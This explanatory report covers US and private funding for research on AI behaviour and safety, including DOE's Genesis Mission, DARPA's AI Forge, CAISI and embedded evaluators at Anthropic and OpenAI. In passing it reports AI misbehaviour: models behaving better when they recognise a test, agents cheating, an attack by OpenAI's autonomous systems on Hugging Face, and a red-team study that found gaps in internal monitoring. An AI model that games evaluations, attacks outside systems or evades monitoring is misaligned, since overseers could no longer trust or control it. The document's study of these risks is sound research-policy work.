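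## The Genesis Mission and federal programs for studying AI itself

An agency can steer research through its funding calls before an appointee reviews any proposal. DOE's main AI call of 2026 funded scientists to use AI in physics, biology, energy and other fields, but offered very little for studying how AI systems behave and fail.

Budgets use "AI research" to describe both using AI for science and studying AI itself. A physicist who trains a model to predict when the plasma in a fusion reactor will become unstable wants to learn about plasma, and would accept any other method that predicted as well. A computer scientist who tries to find out when and why that model gives confident wrong answers is studying AI. Some projects do both, and some, such as designing a faster way to train models, do neither. But most have one main purpose, and researchers learn little about what a chatbot will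 do from a successful prediction about plasma.

### What the Genesis Mission is

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* calls it the nation's flagship program for AI in science and says it unites 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and DOE's national laboratories. DOE leads it with the White House science office and contributes 17 laboratories, including their supercomputers, instruments and decades of experimental data.

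DOE's main project under the mission is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect scientific instruments to supercomputers, AI models trained on the laboratories' own data, and eventually quantum computers. According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), DOE put over $320 million into the first round of work in December 2025 and hopes the platform will double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

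Other agencies are adding their own applications. NIST (2026), the standards agency, joined through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. NSF plans to support automated experiments and very large datasets for training scientific models.

Companies that build frontier models are also taking part. Almeida (2026), in *The $293 Million Bet That AI Can Crack America's Hardest Science Problems*, counts 24 technology companies that have signed memorandums of understanding with DOE, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Such memorandums are usually non-binding statements of intent. DOE also announced a consortium in February 2026 whose members "intend to contribute" computing power, expertise and AI tokens, meaning free use of their models. DOE's slides for applicants, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), don't include an estimate of what these contributions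 are worth.

Companies can also receive federal money through the program. The companies on a project can together expect up to 20% of its budget, and each must pay at least 20% of the cost of its own research, or half the cost of demonstrating a commercial product.

Donated models are less of a problem here than in NAIRR. Anthropic has no obvious stake in what a fusion scientist using Claude concludes about plasma, but it would have one if she measured how often Claude made up data.

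### The $293 million call

On 17 March 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) invited teams to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges, according to its *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). In Phase I, a team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to build a research process that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives a real advantage. After about six months, DOE decides whether the team may compete for Phase II, which lasts three years and pays roughly $6 million to $15 million. Only a small fraction of Phase I teams will advance, and the other projects will end, according to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026).

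A Phase I award lasts nine months, less than one year of a doctoral student's training, so it suits a group that is already staffed.

In July DOE selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them (60%), national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The universities' share of the money is unknown because DOE gave no dollar total for the awards, as the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* notes. If all 168 university-led projects were Phase I awards, they would total $84 million to $126 million. Universities would share some of that with their partners, but they would also receive money from projects that others lead.

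In October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards totaling $159 million, about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. Universities lead at least half of the 12, including Harvard, whose new NSF awards had been on hold in the spring. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects on fusion, RNA, enzymes, geothermal energy, rare-earth metals and particle accelerators. The largest July award, $60 million over three years, will go to a project that uses AI to develop nuclear reactors faster. This award is nearly seven times what NSF gave NDIF to open up large models for study.

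Seventeen of the call's 21 topics concern a branch of science, engineering or energy. The other four cover needs that many projects share: updating scientific software, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity for research that relies on AI, and modeling fluids. A team could study AI itself under the reasoning and cybersecurity topics, for example by testing whether a model's scientific reasoning is sound or whether an attacker could trick an agent that runs laboratory equipment.

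Every Phase I team must measure the advantage it gets from AI, which is also a kind of evaluation. But a team can show that AI made its work three times faster without learning why the model sometimes fails.

### Who can apply in six weeks

Phase I applications were due on 28 April, 42 days after the call opened. Allen and Taufer cite the call as their example of a fast, collaborative competition that may favor institutions with established teams, partnerships and enough administrators to respond quickly.

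Each team needed members from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or nonprofits. To apply, a professor therefore had to find an outside partner, divide up the work and the budget, and get a letter of commitment from every institution involved. She also needed her own university's approval, because an institution could lead only one application in each of the 99 narrow subjects that DOE calls focus areas.

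Meanwhile, the details were still changing. When DOE held its webinar for applicants on 26 March, it had not yet posted two of the legal agreements that winners might have to sign. On 10 April, 18 days before the deadline, it dropped one focus area because it had no funding for it.

A university that already works with a national laboratory may have most of this paperwork on file, while one that has never done so could spend six weeks on the partnership agreement alone. The awards also use "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of federal contract that a small grants office may never have handled. The terms of DOE's fastest version are non-negotiable, but someone still has to understand them before the university signs.

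A large Phase II team must include both a national laboratory and a company, while a university is "strongly encouraged but not required". In March, DOE told prospective Phase I winners to apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, though it said the date could change. That deadline is less than five months after DOE selected the winners.

Some institutions are part of many winning projects. MIT is part of 15 Phase I projects. Brookhaven, a DOE laboratory in New York State, leads seven and contributes to 30 more, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026). This is weak evidence that the deadline kept others out, since large research institutions win many awards under any rules. The July projects involve 142 universities. DOE also did not ask for a preliminary application in Phase I or matching money from universities,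 and the consortium offered to help applicants find partners. The people most affected by the deadline probably never applied, so they would not appear on any list of winners or losers.

Speed also has advantages. DOE chose its first projects 85 days after the deadline, about half the time NSF aims to take. Research on frontier models would benefit more from quick decisions than nuclear engineering does, because the models change so fast.

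### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's clearest attempt to fund AI safety as a subject of its own was a much smaller program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it opened in 2023 with Open Philanthropy, one of the funders that later paid for HAL. The program offered about $20 million for research on building learning systems that behave safely, and on showing that they do, including in situations their designers did not foresee. That October, NSF announced a first group of awards totaling $10.9 million, less than the average amount of a single Genesis Phase II award.

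By December 2026 there was no public sign of a new call. Computer scientists can still propose the same work to Future CoRe, but their proposals compete there with those from every other area of computing. A dedicated program protects a new field from that competition while the field is small. The philanthropic contribution gave NSF a reason to set up such a program, but not to continue it once the money had run out.

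### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a new federal program on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control covers methods for keeping a system within the limits its operators set. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. The plan assigned the program to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, in collaboration with NSF and CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models.

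The plan also called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems and a national research strategy that prioritized the same three subjects. Neither would provide ongoing funding for a laboratory, so the DARPA program mattered most to universities.

The result is AI Forge. In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from the military (DARPA, 2026). In June they published a list of research challenges and asked universities what they could contribute. Each university had to send a single response, approved by its provost or head of research (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). Short proposals and a "pitch day" were to follow. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, counts 15 challenges and reports that projects will receive $750,000 to $3 million. An ordinary NSF computing project can get at most $1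 million.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect important security questions because the answers have no immediate commercial use. This is only partly convincing for these three subjects, because companies already work on interpretability and robustness, and customers don't want agents that anyone can hijack. The case for public money is stronger for questions whose answers a company would rather not know or would not publish.

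AI Forge could let academics work on frontier AI companies' own models, which NDIF can't. DARPA told universities that it wanted to combine their expertise with the capabilities of these companies. If that included access to activations, a university could check whether a result from Llama holds for Claude. NSF's *AI Forge* promises a better "exchange of talent and ideas" with the companies but does not mention access to activations.

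The companies will also have some influence over the research. According to the same page, universities will lead the projects, but a forum of industry, university and government participants will "identify, fund and manage" them. A study the developer helped to choose can still be honest and useful, but it is less independent than one the developer could not have stopped. Because the forum has to consider the interests of eight AI companies, it may favor questions about attackers over questions about the companies' own claims.

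NSF said the AI Forge forum would open in summer 2026, run by a nonprofit. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the forum's site, lists 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. The Action Plan's main research program therefore seems not to have paid for any research by the time that page went up. DOE, by contrast, selected 278 projects eight months after the president's order, but it already had laboratories and grant programs, while DARPA and NSF had to create a new organization.

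Another DARPA program, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that works by explicit logical rules. It pays up to $2 million over two years, according to Granted AI, and requires teams to release their software openly. CLARA aims to build AI that people can trust in medicine or military command. This could lead to safer systems, but it won't reveal much about the ones companies sell today.

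### The government's own testers

CAISI, which is part of NIST, studies frontier models directly. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff test major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary and give access to government employees, not academics. CAISI recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

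The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the center since then (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

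By August the center had also stopped publishing its test results, and members of Congress were asking why. Outside researchers lose results they could use to choose which models to study or to check their own findings. For example, companies and private research groups produce most public tests of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is one of the few exceptions.

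Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings that embarrass the industry or the president. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. But a larger budget would help outside researchers only if the center started publishing again.

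The administration has asked Congress for that larger budget. Its 2027 request would raise the center's funding to $27 million and pay for 34 new positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would go to testing American and foreign models for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would support research on frontier models and publication of the results, although the center has stopped publishing such results. The request ties this money to AI that "protects free speech and American values", so some of it may go to tests for political bias.

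The committee's account of the request mentions no grants to universities. A better-funded center might therefore compete with universities for the few people who know how to test frontier models. Until Congress passes a full-year budget, the center will probably have about as much funding as it had in 2026.

### Does federal AI money mostly buy applications?

The amounts below cover different periods, and some overlap, since NSF's AI total probably includes several of its programs:

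| Program | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, first awards (December 2025) | over $320M | Using AI in science |
| Genesis Mission call (March 2026) | $294M | Using AI in science and energy; may include some study of AI, amount unknown |
| NSF, all AI | $655M requested for 2027 | Using, building and studying AI, plus education; no breakdown |
| NSF's AI institutes, 2025 round | $100M | Mostly using AI; no breakdown |
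| OMAI, NSF's share | $75M over five years | Both; no breakdown |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | about $20M | Studying and building safe AI |
| NDIF | $9M over four years | Studying AI |
| AI Forge | $0.75M–$3M per project; total unknown | Studying AI |
| CLARA | up to $2M per award; total unknown | Building more dependable AI |
| CAISI | $10M a year | Studying AI, by government staff |

The two Genesis entries total about $614 million, about 16 times the $39 million total for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NDIF and a year of CAISI. If AI Forge funded one project on each of its 15 challenges at the highest reported price, the smaller total would rise by $45 million and the ratio would fall to about 7.

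The largest unknown is how much of NSF's $655 million AI budget goes to studying AI systems. Even if half did, which is a very generous assumption, the total for studying AI would be about $410 million, against more than $940 million for everything else. The claim that federal AI money goes mostly to applications would therefore still hold, although some of that larger sum would go to education and to building new kinds of AI. Secret research on AI security could narrow the gap, and applied AI projects at other agencies would widen it.

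Studying AI often costs much less than applying it to other sciences, so a funding gap doesn't prove that the study of AI is neglected. A fusion team needs data from an experimental reactor, while a team testing AI agents mostly needs API credits and time. The $159 million that DOE gave 12 Phase II teams would pay for the eight-fold repeat of the HAL tests nearly 500 times. The study of AI lacks the steady, fairly modest funding it needs, and the lapse of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is better evidence of neglect than the size of the Genesis Mission.

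Supporters of applied programs can also reply that hardware and skills carry over to research on AI itself. The same GPU can run a lie-detection probe or a plasma model, and NAIRR serves researchers who do either. A chemistry student who spends three years getting AI agents to plan experiments will learn a lot about how the agents fail, and can later use that knowledge in an evaluation group.

Genesis teams may produce the kind of expert-written tasks that make hard benchmarks expensive. Nearly 300 teams of scientists are comparing AI's work with their own on real problems, and DOE requires data-sharing plans that cover how others can replicate the results. If the teams publish their failures as well as their successes, evaluators could turn some of those problems into tests that no company designed.

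The argument is weaker for the Genesis Mission's own computers. DOE promises platform access to teams that win awards, then allocates computing time through a separate process. It still expects demand to exceed supply. A researcher who wants to study deception in a large model would first have to win an award for a different project, and the computing time would be meant for that project.

Researchers also go where the funding is. Allen and Taufer note that universities may direct hiring and teaching toward subjects with plenty of outside money, and that professors who need grants for promotion may choose fundable topics over the ones they think matter most. A young computer scientist who wants to study why AI agents cheat can see hundreds of new awards for using agents in laboratories, and may reasonably decide to join a team that uses them for fusion research instead.

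## Outside evaluators who depend on company access and private money

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let small groups of embedded evaluators from outside the companies work in their offices and study their closed models with some of the access employees have. No federal program had arranged such access for a university. Outside testers had previously worked mostly with models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has supported such tests since it launched GPT-4.

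Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model only when it is nearly finished is too late and shows too little. A company's own staff use a model long before the public does, so it can cause harm before the final test. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Apollo adds that a final test could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument, but the first two points would hold whoever made them.

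### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. Anthropic gave the six team members computers and desks, and they can use about the same internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

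Donors pay METR's salaries. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it "significant free tokens" (free use of their models). Its named donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, but no US federal agency. In a progress report, METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, half of CAISI's annual budget.

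METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, though METR relies on Anthropic's permission and has none of the examiners' legal powers.

The first large results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose the removals and describe the kinds of evidence removed.

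A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't see most of the evidence behind this disagreement. METR also says much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another scientist might have reached a different conclusion.

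METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, and called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals nobody had given them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

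Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year per company, or 20 times CAISI's current budget.

Anthropic will pay for the Accenture work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in around $70 billion a year and could survive losing the contract, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR does. EconoTimes reports that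 by 15 December 2026 Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to fund and otherwise support this kind of work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, soon after Anthropic did. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Each of the four organizations has an agreed subject and gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for it, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

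Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. The interpretability company Goodfire will examine models' internal calculations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

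OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers will often know that something is missing but not what it is.

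Several safety researchers complained that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list. Employees often know about problems an outsider wouldn't think to ask about, and a worried employee may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

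The Apollo and Transluce projects were due to finish after early December, but METR had already published a related study, "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems", in October. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors AI agents inside the company. They found several gaps, one of which was that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A university team using the public API could not have found this gap, because it was in OpenAI's internal monitoring rather than in the product it sells.

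### What a university group can get

Most academics can apply only for free access to models that anyone can pay to use. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of API credits, which expired after a year, and reviewed applications once a quarter. Anthropic had a similar program for research on safety and alignment, the problem of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. At the median prices for testing AI agents, $1,000 would pay to run one agent once on seven standard benchmarks, or cover about a quarter of the cost of a careful study of how reliably three agents fix bugs.

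Embedded evaluators have access that larger credits would not give academics. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full reasoning the models wrote before answering. Companies usually hide this reasoning from customers or summarize it, so a university group may see an agent cheat without seeing the reasoning that led up to it.

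The companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer a model, get around its safeguards or use its answers to develop a competing model. These rules have legitimate purposes, but a researcher may have to break one to find out whether a safeguard works. The company could then close the account, which would end the study and might leave the rest of the laboratory without access. The researcher might also fear a lawsuit under computer crime or copyright law.

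In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting these protections. The promise not to suspend accounts matters more for everyday work, because a company can close an account in minutes without going to court.

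Criminals could claim to be researchers. Checking people in advance would reduce this risk, but it would favor those with university posts over the independent testers who find many problems. Reviewing suspensions afterward would be fairer to independent testers, though it could come too late to save an experiment. Companies could combine the two by approving known groups in advance and giving everyone else a quick appeal.

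Federal law offers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research. In October 2024, federal copyright officials rejected a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks. They concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. If that is right, a new copyright exemption would help less than a promise from the companies to protect researchers, or a law requiring one. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard version of such a promise, which protects researchers only at AI companies that adopt it.

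### Foundations and foreign governments

Academics who want money for staff as well as credits can apply to several private and foreign funders. These are some of the main sums they have announced for research on AI safety:

| Funder | Amount | Announced | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | over $10M | October 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists |
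| Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) | about $40M | February 2025 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M for 27 projects | February 2025 | Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy |
| Alignment Project | £15M, later £27M | July 2025 and February 2026 | The British government, with foundations, companies and other governments |

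The total is roughly $95 million at recent exchange rates. Some of it overlaps because Schmidt Sciences also supports the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving also makes many other grants. The largest federal programs devoted to studying AI that universities could apply to or use, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and NDIF, total about $29 million, part of which came from Open Philanthropy. Private and foreign funders have therefore probably done more than the federal government to establish AI safety as a distinct subject.

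American universities will receive only part of the $95 million, because the Alignment Project has supported 60 projects in eight countries and some of the other money goes to nonprofits. If they received a third of the total, they would get about as much as those two federal programs provided. The full amount is about a third of DOE's $293 million Genesis call.

The Alignment Project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, so its largest are bigger than an ordinary NSF computing award. Amazon, one of its supporters, offered cloud credits. Foundations' lower overhead rates leave more of each grant for research than federal rates do. If overhead is charged on all direct costs, a $500,000 grant leaves about $455,000 for research at a 10% rate and about $323,000 at a 55% rate. But a department that replaced all its federal money with foundation grants could have trouble paying for its buildings.

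A private funder can also stop taking proposals after a single round. A professor who hires a student on a two-year foundation grant then has to find money for the rest of the student's degree, perhaps from a federal program that has no category for the subject.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Embedded evaluators learn about closed models without the public paying to train or run them. METR's donors probably couldn't afford to rent the computing for a reinforcement learning run as large as OpenAI's. Embedded evaluators can also work on a model while its developer still has time to change it. An uncompromising evaluator that companies refused to admit would learn much less.

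An evaluator that wants to keep its access to a company has a reason to be careful about criticizing it. METR admits in its Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the process and some of its judgment calls. Even without a threat from the company, an evaluator may soften a sentence or drop a minor complaint to keep a relationship that it needs for more important work.

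In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared center alongside some of those employees. Gyges compares this to financial auditing, where living with or dating someone at the audited company would normally disqualify an accountant. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

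METR lacks authority, as Gyges says, and Anthropic could correct that only by signing a contract it couldn't easily end or by supporting a law. Too strict a rule on personal ties could do harm, however. Relatively few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI. An evaluator without such people might miss important problems. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could at least slow movement between developers and evaluators.

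Some donors also have ties to the companies. METR's stated ban covers frontier companies' employees but doesn't mention investors. It accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Moskovitz was also an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of what is now Coefficient Giving, went to work at Anthropic. There is no public evidence that any of them has influenced a finding. But an academic who leaves federal funding to escape political pressure may end up relying on people who have a stake in the company under study or friends who work there.

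Evaluators face different commercial pressures. Apollo offers Watcher, a monitoring product that AI companies might buy. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and according to Mowshowitz, Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but a company that could be worth billions to OpenAI has more reason to please it than a tenured professor does.

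Relying on a small group of funders also narrows the choice of subjects. Schmidt Sciences supports METR and the Alignment Project, and both it and Open Philanthropy helped fund HAL. These funders care especially about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A sociologist who studies how chatbots affect lonely people, for example, may have trouble getting money from them, and NSF planned to close the directorate that would be the natural alternative.

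Companies' own research shows a similar preference. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly published on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems after release, such as bias. The study also found gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive features. Counting papers doesn't measure their quality or show what companies study in private, but problems in these areas could lose a company customers or expose it to lawsuits. Most of the embedded assessments also concern models during training and internal use, so they won't fill this gap.

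Better access won't settle every dispute, because researchers still lack reliable ways to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this makes talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety premature. Financial auditors check accounts against agreed rules, while AI evaluators often have to decide what the evidence means. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference in October that evaluators' methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

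This makes the redactions a bigger problem than they would be in a mature field. If everyone agreed on how to measure the risk, readers could accept an expert's result without seeing all the data, but experts are still working out the method, so other scientists need the data to find mistakes. METR's reports provide something academic research can't, but their most sensitive conclusions rest on the judgment of a few people until someone else can examine the same evidence.

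### Reserving company compute for safety research

Companies could also set aside some of their compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes several versions of this idea. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of spending on AI research and development to go to safety and ethical use. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research.

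OpenAI has already made a promise of this kind. In 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised compute. Outsiders had no way to check how the company was using its compute, so a new pledge would need some form of monitoring.

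Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether the extra compute should come from customers or from research on more capable models. In his model of a single company, 50% of compute initially goes to that research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The speed of progress rises with the square root of the compute used for research, and total compute doubles every six months. After 18 months, the company reaches AI that outperforms top experts.

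If the company doubled the safety share to 10% by taking five points from capability research, research at any given level of ability would run at √(45/50), or 95%, of its former speed. Because compute keeps growing, the company would reach the same endpoint in about 18.6 months, a delay of less than three weeks. The delay is short partly because the square root makes each extra chip less useful than the one before.

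Gan finds that it is better to take compute for safety research from customers if the chips used for capability research become available for safety as soon as the push for more capable models ends. Otherwise, some of the compute should come from capability research too. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a large early investment in safety using compute taken from customers lowers that chance to 51%. These percentages follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing that a company can reserve compute for safety without slowing down much.

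Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder. Monitoring a company's computers can show whether they are training a model or serving customers, but it can't easily show whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable, and many experiments do both. A company could meet a quota by relabeling work it already planned to do, unless outsiders could see the projects.

Even a small reserved share of computing would be large by academic standards. A tenth of the computing used in one 10²⁶-operation run would be about 6.9 million GPU-hours, more than half of what the five federal systems with H100s can supply in a year. But the company could give all of it to its own staff. To support independent research, it would have to let outsiders run experiments on its closed models, perhaps through a service like the one Bau and colleagues proposed, and let someone else choose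 the projects.
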